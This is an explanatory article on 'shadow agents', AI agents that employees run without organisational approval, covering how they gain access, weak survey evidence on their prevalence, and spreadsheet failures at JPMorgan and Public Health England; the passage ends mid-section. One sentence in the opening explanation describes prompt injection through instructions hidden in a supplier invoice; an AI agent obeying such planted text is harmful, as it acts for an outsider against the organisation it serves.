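# Shadow agents: AI agents that employees build or run without their organisation's approval

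## What a shadow agent is

A shadow agent is an AI agent that someone uses for an organisation's work without the organisation having reviewed and approved it for that use. The user is usually an employee with a tedious task to do. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, chooses actions in a loop and ordinary programs, called tools, carry them out. A tool might search a mailbox, change a file or send a message.

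The term is recent. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* listed "Shadow Agent" risks among new problems for security teams. SiliconANGLE (2025), reporting on the forecast in November, described unauthorised agents that employees deploy to automate tasks, creating data flows that nobody controls. Employees have brought in or built their own software for about as long as they have had computers on their desks. Unlike a home-made spreadsheet or macro, though, an agent does not follow steps that its author fixed in advance.

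### One task, done by a chatbot and by an agent

Suppose an accounts clerk handles supplier invoices, which arrive in a shared mailbox. A manager has to approve each invoice before the company can pay it, and managers sometimes forget. The clerk can paste an invoice into a chatbot and get back the due date and a polite draft reminder, but still has to find the right manager, copy the draft into an email and send it.

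Now the clerk sets up an agent with a standing instruction to check the new invoices every morning and remind whoever must approve any that are due within five days. The clerk connects three tools, which search the mailbox, look up approvers in a spreadsheet and send email. A morning's run might go as follows.

1. The agent software sends the model the clerk's instruction and a description of each tool.
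2. The model returns a structured request instead of prose: run the mailbox search for invoices received since yesterday.
3. The software runs the search and passes the result, four emails and the text of their attachments, back to the model.
4. One invoice, from a packaging firm, falls due on Thursday. The model's next output is a request to look up the approver for that firm.
5. The software returns a name. The model outputs a request to email that manager, with the wording of the reminder, and the software sends it.
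6. The model returns an ordinary sentence reporting one reminder sent. It contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

The model itself never accesses the mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only emits a request, which other software executes before returning the result. What an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the tools and access connected by its builder, meaning the employee who writes, configures or installs it. The same model could only describe a reminder if it had no email tool, but could move money if the builder added a tool for making payments.

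After step 3, the model's input includes the text of the supplier's invoice. An outsider who hides instructions in an invoice may therefore be able to steer the agent's next action, an attack known as prompt injection.

Much automation that uses a language model is not an agent. The clerk could have had a program that always ran the search, used a model to extract the due date, and sent the email if the date was close. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* classes that as a workflow, because the code fixes the steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs them. The usage is not settled, and Anthropic notes that some of its customers use "agent" for both.

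An agent can also be any size. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, require an agent to connect to a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have tools that act on its surroundings. A commercial coding assistant meets these criteria, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

### How an agent gets into company systems

The invoice agent needs at least two credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give software access to a system. One is a key for the model, which the model's developer usually bills by use, and the other opens the mailbox. The easiest way to provide access is to run the agent under the clerk's own login, but the agent can then reach everything the clerk can, including folders unrelated to invoices. Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents* describes this as the normal case, with agents inheriting whatever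 permissions the employee had and often acting without a second approval after the first prompt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that an attacker who exploits a vulnerable agent could gain the same data, services and privileges as the agent, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

Many online services let users give an outside application access without sharing their password. The clerk clicks a button to connect the work mailbox, the mailbox provider shows a page listing what the application wants to do, and the clerk agrees. The provider then issues the application a token. This standing permission to act on the user's account is called an OAuth grant, after the technical standard behind it. The application can use it at night and while the clerk is on holiday, and changing the password does not necessarily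 end it. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for the connectors that link Claude to other services. Users sign in to each connector separately, the permissions mirror the user's own access, and the user can disconnect at any time but has to remember to do so.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. If someone has already written a server for the company's accounting system, the clerk can add it to the agent by editing a settings file, without writing the connection. Some servers run on the internet and others run locally, on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand.

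In the set-up that documentation describes, the Claude desktop application asks the user to allow each file operation before it happens. This is a useful safeguard, but the permission comes from the employee, not the organisation.

### Shadow IT, shadow AI and shadow agents

Shadow IT is any technology that people use for an organisation's work without its IT department's approval. Shadow AI is shadow IT that uses AI, including chatbots and agents, and shadow agents are shadow AI that takes actions.

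Sources differ on what makes a system "shadow". Canale and Soulis adopt a definition from earlier research based on whether the IT department has formally approved the system. In *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, a review of 107 publications, Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) instead define it by whether the system is covert, meaning that staff create or use it without the IT department's involvement or knowledge. They use "business-managed IT" for systems that a department runs itself openly. The NCSC's 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, is about "unknown assets".

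Approval is a better test for shadow agents than whether the security team knows about them, because a team can know that an agent exists without knowing which mailboxes it reads. The word "shadow" also suggests more concealment than there usually is. Canale and Soulis describe a typical user who installs an agent to get more done, makes no effort to hide it and often does not know that a policy exists.

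Definitions of shadow AI vary less. In its documentation for administrators, Microsoft applies the term to AI tools and agents that people use without the IT department's knowledge or approval, such as local agents and MCP servers.

### What "unapproved" can mean

"Approval" can refer to three separate things. An organisation may approve the tool, meaning the product or service. It may approve a particular agent, with its instructions, connections and schedule. It may also approve that agent's access to a specific mailbox, ledger or database.

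A low-code tool lets people make software or agents from menus and plain instructions, with little or no programming. Suppose the clerk builds the reminder agent in one that the company bought for all its staff. The company has approved the tool, but nobody has looked at the agent. It is harder to judge whether the agent's access is approved. The clerk is allowed to read the invoices and email managers, but the company has never decided whether software may do both unattended in the clerk's name.

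A company can also approve an agent's purpose and access but not the tool. This happens if the IT department reviews the reminder agent and allows it to read the mailbox, but the clerk then rebuilds it on a private account with another service because the official one is slow. If the clerk instead keeps the official version but connects it to the payments system a few months later, the agent has access that the company did not approve.

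All of these are shadow agents, because under the definition an agent must be approved *for that use*, and a use includes the product, the job and the data. A list of permitted products, which is probably the easiest kind of policy to write, covers only the product.

### Four forms

Canale and Soulis sort agents into nine technical classes to detect them. Four forms are enough to work out who is responsible for an agent and who could notice it.

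| Form | Where it runs | Whose credentials it uses | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made agent installed on a work computer | The employee's machine, usually with the model on a provider's servers | The employee's login and whatever the employee is signed in to | Whoever manages the device, if anyone does |
| Script the employee wrote | The employee's machine, or a server the employee can use | The employee's login, plus keys stored with the script | Often only the builder |
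| Agent made with a low-code tool | The vendor's cloud, often within a product the organisation already pays for | Often the builder's own connections | The product's administrators, if they look |
| Outside agent service connected to a work account | The service's own servers | An OAuth grant from the employee's account | Administrators of the work account |

Ready-made agents include coding assistants and general-purpose programs such as OpenClaw, which reached many work computers in early 2026. An organisation can at least search for these by name and look for an installed copy. As of May 2026, however, Microsoft's preview feature for finding such agents covered only Windows machines enrolled in Intune, its device-management service, which left out employees' own laptops.

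A script is harder to notice because it has no product name or installer. It will not appear in an inventory (an organisation's list of the systems it runs, with their owners and purposes) compiled from installed software. While it runs, it looks much like any other small program that connects to a web service. The keys may be in the same folder, so a colleague who copies the script to try it can also get the builder's access.

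Whether an organisation can see what employees build with low-code tools depends on how it has set up the product. *Business-managed IT* (Kopper, Fuerstenau and colleagues, 2018) describes a bank whose IT department ran a self-service platform on which other departments could link applications through a graphical interface. The platform documented and logged every link automatically. This was well before language-model agents, but an agent product can keep a similar record. The record shows administrators that an agent exists, but somebody still has to review it. If a shared agent runs on the builder's connections, colleagues who use it may be able to get at data that they could not open themselves.

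An agent that runs on an outside service leaves the fewest traces on the employee's machine, possibly none. Canale and Soulis exclude agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud from their detection work for that reason. Such an agent keeps working when the laptop is shut. The organisation can look for it in the list of applications that have access to its email and document accounts.

The forms mix in practice. A script can call an MCP server on the internet, and an installed agent can write a second agent and schedule it to run.

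### Hard cases

Suppose a software company approves a coding agent for its developers, and one of them, trying to find a fault, gives it the password to the live database of customers' records. Every program on the developer's machine is approved, so whether the agent is now a shadow agent depends on which uses the company approved. If the company reviewed the agent only for writing and testing code on copies of the data, nobody has reviewed it for changing live records. If the company's rules let developers use any password they hold through any approved tool, the company has approved this use too, perhaps without having thought about it.

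Under the older research, the first version would probably count as misuse of official IT rather than shadow IT. The classification in Klotz and colleagues separates unofficial IT from the misuse of official IT, and puts shadow IT under the former. That division suits software whose functions stay the same whoever uses it, but it suits agents badly because a new password can let an assistant that edits test files delete customer records, with no new software for anyone to find.

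A manager may know about an agent when the IT department does not. Kopper and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree, and one of their cases is close to this. Marketing staff at a German electronics company bought an online system for organising events. Some managers in IT, marketing and sales knew about it, but the head of marketing's own office and the compliance department did not. An IT project manager who knew about the system admitted having no detailed insight into it and not having started to monitor it. Kopper and colleagues call the system only partially overt, because they define a system as overt when the relevant people are aware of it, monitor it and enforce the existing controls.

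By that standard, a manager does not approve the reminder agent just by seeing it work and liking it. A manager can approve an agent if the organisation has given managers that authority and the manager has reviewed what the agent does and what it can access. The approval need not come from the IT department. Kopper and colleagues also describe a retailer whose board paid for the e-commerce department to build and run its own web shop, separately from central IT. The shop was not hidden, and an agent that a board had reviewed and approved in the same way would not be a shadow agent, even if the IT department disapproved of it.

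The last case is an approved agent whose builder has left. DataRobot's *Shadow agents*, a software vendor's blog post, lists the lack of an assigned owner among the usual signs of a shadow agent, and an approved agent without an owner causes much the same practical problems. If it ran under the builder's login, it may stop without warning when the IT department closes the account. If it runs on a separate key, it may carry on for years with nobody reading its output. The agent is now unsupervised, but the organisation reviewed and approved it for this use, so the departure alone does not make it a shadow agent unless the approval required a named owner. It becomes one once somebody puts it to a new use without another review, for instance when the clerk's successor has the reminder agent contact customers who are late in paying.

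## How many employees use unapproved agents

Nobody has a reliable count of the employees who use unapproved agents. Employees readily report using AI tools without permission, but the surveys that ask them rarely separate agents from chatbots. The figures for agents come mostly from security managers, who may not know what employees run. Companies that sell software for finding agents paid for much of that research.

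### Microsoft's two figures

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a security report published in February 2026, is the source of the best-known figure. It reported that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned AI agents for work. Microsoft headlined a regional press release "Nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents at work". The Indian trade publication DQIndia described the 29% as "admitting" to it in *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents, but security lags behind*.

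The respondents to this survey were data security leaders, not employees reporting their own use of agents. Hypothesis Group, a research firm that Microsoft commissioned, questioned 1,725 of these leaders in ten countries between 16 July and 11 August 2025. They were chief information security officers and managers close to that rank, at companies with at least 500 staff. The sample left out government, education and non-profits.

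Microsoft's report on the survey, *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), contains neither the 29% nor the question behind it. Its closest finding is that 38% of the leaders were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight. We can therefore only infer how a survey of security leaders produced a percentage of employees. The same report charts the share of employees who use personal credentials for generative AI (58%), based on the leaders' answers. For the 29%, each leader probably estimated a share for their own company and Hypothesis averaged the answers. If 29% of the leaders had instead reported that *some* of their employees used unsanctioned agents, the figure would be a share of companies, and the share of employees could be tiny.

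Even on the kinder reading, the 29% is an average of managers' guesses about something that employees do without asking them.

Microsoft also measured agent use through telemetry, the usage data that its products send back to it. *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, the blog post that announced the report, states that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. The figure covers agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Agent Builder and in use during the last 28 days of November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and, in that period, had at least one exchange with a user or ran at least once on its own. One active agent was enough for a company of any size to be counted.

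Telemetry of this kind records that an agent ran, not whether anybody reviewed it, so the 80% figure would be the same if every agent had approval. Microsoft acknowledges in *Cyber Pulse* that IT departments have sanctioned some of these agents and not others, but it doesn't say how many of each. The figure also leaves out agents that employees built or installed outside those two products. It does show that most of the largest American companies had at least one working agent by the end of 2025.

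### Interviews at 27 Australian infrastructure operators

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, got a very different answer by interviewing managers. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) spoke to 32 people at 27 organisations that run communications, energy, water and sewerage services. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and all were held between December 2025 and April 2026.

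All but one of the organisations reported shadow AI, and the exception credited its early blocking of unapproved tools. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and get help with code. The incidents that managers described involved similar uses, with people uploading engineering drawings, spreadsheets and, in one case, code containing personal information.

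None of the organisations reported evidence of shadow agents. "It's just chat," one participant said, and another had seen no use of agent platforms such as CrewAI. The managers assumed that employees used unapproved chatbots, but believed that none used unapproved agents. If they were right, anyone who used the shadow AI figures to estimate the use of shadow agents in these organisations would greatly overestimate it.

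The participants' accounts may not have been accurate. Eighteen of the 32 participants were executives or senior managers, two worked in architecture or IT operations, and one worked in security and risk. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not inspect computers or logs. They acknowledge that participants saw only part of what was happening and that their accounts may under-represent what frontline staff do.

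One interview shows how an agent could escape notice. Staff at that organisation had been building their own retrieval systems, which look up passages in a set of documents and feed them to a language model to answer questions. Managers found out only when the builders wanted to share the systems. An employee who runs an agent for their own use alone has no need to share it, so managers may never find out. Other participants described administrators who "can install anything" and who deployed tools without seeking approval. A manager could honestly have told CSIRO that they knew of no shadow agents even if employees were running a dozen.

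### How 29% and none can both be true

Microsoft and CSIRO studied different kinds of employer. The CSIRO study covered 27 infrastructure operators, which work under strict regulation, and some of them had switched off agent features in the tools they allowed. Thirteen were public bodies, which Microsoft's survey excluded. Only 150 of Microsoft's 1,725 respondents worked in Australia.

Hypothesis finished its survey almost four months before CSIRO's first interview, so growth in the use of agents cannot explain why its figure is higher. Timing matters more for comparisons with surveys from later in 2026, because OpenClaw spread to work computers while the CSIRO interviews were under way. A manager interviewed in December could hardly have reported it.

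A looser meaning of "agent" may account for much of the gap. The CSIRO participants were talking about agent platforms and covert autonomous systems, but respondents to an online questionnaire may count far more tools as agents. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), for example, a question to executives described agents as autonomous systems that act "without human intervention" and gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples. Many people use the first as a chatbot and the second to complete lines of code. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, found that 68% of the knowledge workers it surveyed used agents, but some of them may only have asked Copilot to summarise a meeting. Neither of Microsoft's reports includes the definition of "agent" that Hypothesis gave its respondents.

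### What employees report about themselves

Surveying employees avoids relying on managers who cannot see unapproved use. Okta and the software company PagerDuty have both done this, and *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports PagerDuty's results. Lenovo ran a larger survey, which Help Net Security summarises in *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The largest is a 2025 global study that Canale and Soulis cite in their review of the field.

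| Survey | Who answered | What they reported doing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global study, 2025, cited by Canale and Soulis | 48,000 people | Using AI in ways that break their organisation's policies | 44% |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries | Ever using an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% |
| PagerDuty, April 2026, in Janke | 1,250 office professionals in four countries, outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Using AI tools that they believed company policy did not permit | 66% |
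| Lenovo, 2026, in Help Net Security | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations | Using AI outside the IT department's governance | One-fifth to one-third |

The results differ so much partly because the survey questions were different. Okta's question included the word "ever", so its figure includes people who experimented once, years ago. It also includes people whose manager approved the tool or whose company lets staff choose, since neither is explicit approval from IT. PagerDuty's question is stricter because it covers only employees who believed they were breaking a rule, yet it produced the highest share.

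The percentages are also shares of different groups. Okta surveyed only workers who had used AI in the previous three months, so non-users could not lower its figure. Janke describes the 66% in one place as a share of office professionals and in another as a share of those who have used AI. Okta's national figures range from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, but only a tenth of its respondents, perhaps fifty workers, were from France.

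None of the four gives a figure for unapproved agents, and Okta's percentages can't be combined to produce one. If 68% of workers used agents and 52% had used an unapproved tool, at least 20% did both. But a worker could do both by running an approved agent and pasting text into an unapproved chatbot. On Okta's numbers, the share who had used an unapproved agent could be anything from zero to 52%.

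Employees may also be reluctant to disclose their use. In the global study, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. An anonymous survey overcomes some of that reluctance, but it will miss employees who do not realise that a feature they switched on is an agent, or that it needed approval.

### What security teams have found

In January 2026, the industry association Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals about unapproved agents in an online survey. In the past year, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents, and 41% had done so more than once. Respondents most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments, which 51% named.

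The Alliance's headline was that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure counts companies that discovered at least one such agent in a year. Once the security team has discovered an agent, it is no longer unknown, and the team may have shut it down. An unknown agent is also not necessarily unapproved, since another department may have approved it.

The survey is more informative about managers' confidence. Of its respondents, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents. Many of them must also have been surprised by an agent in the past year, since the confident and surprised shares add up to far more than 100%. This overlap makes the assurances CSIRO heard at about the same time less convincing, although the Alliance's respondents worked in organisations of all kinds.

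An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, published as *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. In it, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. This is the closest any of these sources comes to a count, but the range is too wide to be much use, because a company with one forgotten script falls in the same group as a company with 100 agents that have access to customer data.

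In the autumn survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving agents in the past year, compared with 65% in January. Such incidents may have become more common, but the increase could also come from the new sample and questionnaire. Both figures include incidents involving approved agents, so neither measures the harm that shadow agents cause. In the January survey, no respondent with an incident said the business had escaped material impact, which is hard to believe because some incidents should be minor.

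### Who paid for the surveys

Token Security paid for the Alliance's January survey, and Zenity paid for the autumn one. Each company wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who analysed the results on their own. Both sponsors sell software that discovers agents. Okta also sells such software, and its first recommendation to readers is to assume that shadow AI exists and look for it with tools such as Okta's. Microsoft uses *Cyber Pulse* to promote Agent 365, its product for registering and monitoring agents.

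A vendor's commercial interest probably influences which questions it includes in a survey and which result it puts first in the press release. It has little reason to publicise a finding that unapproved agents are few and harmless. The survey answers can still be accurate.

Some headlines go further than the data. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by the software company Veeam in which 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had automated AI workflows touching sensitive data "without full oversight". An approved workflow that nobody watches closely would fit that description. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Reco found four in five AI tools running without IT oversight. This is a share of tools, not employees, so one employee who tries ten obscure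 apps can affect it more than a thousand colleagues who all use the approved chatbot.

Verizon described the same figure in two different ways. Its 2026 breach report, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), classed 45% of employees as regular users of AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not". Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described the same 45% as employees using unapproved "shadow AI".

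### Breaches involving shadow AI

IBM's annual breach study (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations, all of which suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, 43% of the organisations had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

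Press accounts differ on what the 43% is a share of. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) treats it as a share of security incidents. The comparison with the previous year suggests it is a share of organisations, because IBM (2025) reported that one in five organisations had suffered a breach due to shadow AI.

On either reading, the figure covers only organisations that had a breach, so the rate among all companies could be much lower. Ponemon recruits a new, non-random sample each year, so the doubling was not measured in a fixed group of companies. IBM also sells the kinds of security product that come out well in the findings, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

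The bigger obstacle to counting unapproved agents is the definition of shadow AI. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) describes it as workers downloading or using unapproved internet-based AI tools, which would cover both pasting a customer list into a chatbot and having an agent empty a mailbox. The 2026 edition's most relevant finding on agents is about credentials. Fewer than half of the organisations were actively securing "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that software uses, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). That suggests many would struggle to trace an agent's actions, but it does not show how many had one.

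### What the evidence supports, and what would improve it

Unapproved use of chatbots is common. Surveys with different sponsors, countries and questions all found it among at least a fifth of employees, and several found it among around half. By early 2026, most of the security professionals who answered the Alliance's surveys had also come across unapproved agents, but nobody has shown what share of employees use them. The share is probably well below that for unapproved chatbots, since an agent takes more effort to set up, but that is a judgement and the gap may be closing. Microsoft's figure of 29% could be about right, but the survey behind it is weak evidence. Microsoft, CSIRO, Okta and the Alliance had all finished their fieldwork by the end of April 2026, and the technology changes quickly enough that their figures may be out of date.

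A better survey would sample employees at random, including those who never use AI. It would avoid the word "agent" and could instead ask whether, in the past month, any AI software had sent, changed or deleted something at work after choosing the steps itself. It would then ask who, if anyone, had reviewed that use. The researchers would publish the exact wording of the questions, and their funding would come from someone who doesn't sell detection products.

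They would also need to check the answers against computers, lists of connected applications and the organisation's record of approvals. Neither the survey nor the technical search would find every agent, but the overlap between them can help estimate how many both miss. Suppose employees at one company report 40 unapproved agents, a search finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The search has found 30% of the reported agents. If it has also found 30% of all unapproved agents, the company has about 100, of which 42 are on neither list. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. The true number would probably be higher, because agents that employees prefer not to mention are also likely to be hard to find. Matching the lists would mean that the survey could not be fully anonymous, so an outside researcher would have to keep the names from the employer.

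## Spreadsheet failures at JPMorgan and Public Health England

Employees have not been building agents long enough to leave much of a record of failures, but the record for spreadsheets goes back to the 1980s. Spreadsheets are the best-studied kind of end-user computing, the spreadsheets, databases and scripts that staff outside the IT department build for their own work. Two failures come up constantly in warnings about such software. At the American bank JPMorgan, a spreadsheet understated the risk of a portfolio that lost $6.2 billion in 2012. At Public Health England, a limit on file size cut nearly 16,000 positive Covid-19 tests out of the national figures in 2020. Neither spreadsheet was secret, and JPMorgan's had passed a formal review.

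### How JPMorgan came to rely on the model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It put some of the money into credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the apparent risk that companies will default on their debts. One of its London traders held positions so large that the press called him the London Whale.

The bank limited the office's risk with a measure called value at risk, or VaR. A daily VaR of $95 million at the 95% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty. The office's limit was roughly $95 million in January 2012, and the office exceeded it for four days in a row, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), a teaching case on the bank's risk limits. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, and its VaR fell overnight although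 the portfolio had not become any safer. The drop was from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

A mathematician in the London office had built the new model. The bank's management task force, which published its own report on the losses in January 2013, found that the mathematician had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than the bank gave. The model was a series of Excel spreadsheets. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) notes, citing the appendix to the task force's report, that somebody had to copy data from one spreadsheet and paste it into the next to run the model.

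The bank had a Model Review Group to check such models before anyone relied on them. Its reviewers noticed the copying and pasting and considered it prone to error. They also noticed that the model gave some rarely traded contracts the same price from one day to the next, which made those contracts look steadier than they were. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the Chief Investment Office would automate it and correct the pricing. The office did not automate it, and nobody checked whether it had.

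The reviewers were also under pressure. In an email on 23 January, the modeller's manager, a trader, urged the modeller to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the email from the task force's appendix. The task force thought this pressure might have made the reviewers hurry and more willing to overlook the flaws in how the model ran.

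### A sum instead of an average

A VaR model estimates how much a portfolio might lose, based on how much prices and rates usually move. This one measured movements in the correlations between defaults and in hazard rates, which express the chance that a company will default in a given period. The modeller meant to divide the difference between the new rate and the old one by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

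Suppose the old rate is 4 and the new rate is 6. The difference is 2 and the average is 5, so the correct relative change is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The sum is 10, and 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The result would be half the correct one whatever the two rates were, because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average:

(new − old) ÷ (new + old) = ½ × (new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2]

A model that halves every daily movement also halves volatility, the usual size of those movements. In the simplest kind of VaR calculation, the result is proportional to volatility, so VaR halves too. If a portfolio's daily gains and losses have a standard deviation of $60 million, its 95% VaR is about 1.65 times that, or $99 million. With the error, the calculated VaR would be just under $50 million, and a portfolio that was over a $95 million limit would appear to be well below it.

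A column of such results would not look odd, since 0.2 is as believable as 0.4. The error also scaled every result by the same factor, so volatile days still looked more volatile than quiet ones.

JPMorgan's real calculation was more complicated than this. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but it did not determine how much lower the VaR was as a result. It could not tell whether the error affected every instrument in the portfolio, and changes in the correlations would have offset some of the effect. It also could not establish when the error had entered the spreadsheet.

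### How much of the loss came from the error

In May 2012 the bank abandoned the new model and recalculated the office's average VaR for the first quarter with the old one. The figure rose from $67 million to $129 million. The formula error accounts for some unknown part of the increase. The two models also used different methods, and the office had wanted a new one partly because it believed that the old one exaggerated the risk. The frozen prices lowered the new model's result too.

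The lower VaR mattered because under the old model the office would have been over its limit in February and March, and would have had to shrink its positions or ask for a higher limit. Instead the portfolio grew from a net $51 billion in face value at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, dates the approval of the new model to late January and most of the build-up in positions to before 23 March. This timing fits the idea that the faulty figure allowed the traders to take larger positions.

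A good deal of evidence suggests that they would have found room anyway. When the office broke the VaR limit in January, senior managers temporarily raised it. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April, covering several measures unrelated to the faulty spreadsheet. One of these, the comprehensive risk measure, projected around the beginning of March that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figures as "garbage", but the portfolio eventually lost $6.2 billion.

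Traders also valued their positions at favourable prices, which hid some of the losses from senior managers until the spring. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million to correct this. In its slides, JPMorgan Chase listed poor judgement, execution and escalation within the office first among its findings.

The task force consisted of JPMorgan managers investigating their own employer. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the regulatory filing that announced its report, warns that regulators and others might see the facts differently. The Senate investigators did put more weight on the office's wish to lower its reported risk and the capital it had to hold. But both reports agree that the money was lost on bad trades and that the spreadsheet suppressed only one of several warnings. No one can say how much of the $6.2 billion the bank would have kept if the modeller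 had typed the right formula. It could be most of it if managers had then enforced the VaR limit, or close to nothing if they had raised the limit again.

### The missing tests at Public Health England

Public Health England was England's national public health agency when Covid-19 arrived. In the autumn of 2020, commercial laboratories were sending it test results as plain text files, which can have any number of rows. The agency had set up an automatic process to load these files into Excel templates. The results then went to the public dashboard of daily cases and to contact tracers, who phoned people with the virus, asked whom they had been near and told those contacts to isolate.

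The BBC reported that the templates used XLS, an Excel format from the 1980s that holds at most 65,536 rows. Its replacement, XLSX, has been standard since 2007 and holds more than a million. Each test took up several rows, so according to the BBC a template ran out of space at about 1,400 cases. If both figures are right, each case used nearly 50 rows. When a template was full, the process left off the remaining cases. As with the sum at JPMorgan, the output looked normal. The file was valid and the results in it were correct, so only a comparison with the laboratory's original would have revealed that some were missing.

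The process failed once infections rose, when the country most needed it. Between 25 September and 2 October it left out 15,841 positive tests, with the daily number rising from 957 to 4,786. Staff discovered the problem on the night of Friday 2 October and passed all the missing cases to the tracers by one o'clock the next morning. The people who had tested positive had received their results on time, but their contacts had heard nothing, and many of them were presumably still going to work and seeing friends. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said tracers had reached about half of the missing cases by Monday morning.

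About three-quarters of the cases were from the last three days, so the file error delayed their transfer to the tracers by only one to three days. The oldest cases waited just over a week. The tracers then received thousands of extra cases at once, which slowed their work further.

Public Health England had designed this process, its own staff ran it, and ministers quoted its output every day. None of it was shadow IT, so even a strictly enforced rule against unapproved software would have made no difference. The same is true of JPMorgan, where the reviewers knew about the spreadsheets and had identified the weakness. Both organisations lacked a check on the numbers after the system had gone into use. At Public Health England, this could have been as simple as comparing the number of cases in the laboratory's file with the number in the template.

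### Estimating the harm

The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used the failure to measure how well contact tracing works. Researchers can hardly withhold tracing from randomly chosen towns during an epidemic, but the row limit accidentally had a similar effect because some parts of England lost a much larger share of their cases than others. In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), Fetzer and Graeber estimated how many cases in each local area had reached the tracers late. They then compared areas that had similar epidemics before the error but different numbers of late cases, and followed infections and deaths for six weeks.

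Areas with more late cases went on to have more infections and deaths. They estimated that tracing a case on time cut the later infections associated with it by 63% and later deaths by 66%. In an earlier version of the paper, from November 2020, they scaled up the differences between areas to the whole country and estimated more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 additional deaths.

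These totals, including the 1,500 deaths, are statistical estimates, not counts of people traced to particular missing rows. They depend on the assumption that areas with many late cases would otherwise have followed the same course as similar areas with few. Fetzer and Graeber adjusted for each area's earlier trend in infections, but the error was worst where cases were rising fastest, and a new outbreak might not yet have shown in the trend. Universities were also starting their terms in those weeks. If student outbreaks happened to fall in the areas with many late cases, the totals would include some infections caused by those outbreaks rather than by the spreadsheet error.

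The estimate is also large enough to call for some caution. It works out at about eight additional infections for every late case and one additional death for every ten or eleven late cases, which seems a lot for a delay that was mostly under four days. It is not impossible, because each infection can lead to others over six weeks and the backlog may have slowed tracing for everyone else. The error very probably spread the virus and caused deaths, but it is much less certain whether there were 1,500 deaths or a few hundred.

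### How often spreadsheets contain errors

JPMorgan and Public Health England were unlucky in the consequences of their spreadsheet errors, but such errors are common. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent years collecting evidence on this. *Hitting the Wall* (1998), by Panko and Ralph Sprague, describes an experiment in which students were asked to build a spreadsheet for a simple bid. The customer wanted a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. A crew of two would build it in three eight-hour days for $10 an hour each, plus 20% for benefits. The students had to price the wall in lava rock, at $3 a cubic foot, and in brick, adding 30% to the total cost.

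For lava rock, the labour costs $576 and the stone $720, for a total of $1,296. Adding 30% gives a bid of about $1,685. About a third of the students got the task wrong, and roughly 2% of cells contained errors. Among business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience, 24% got it wrong.

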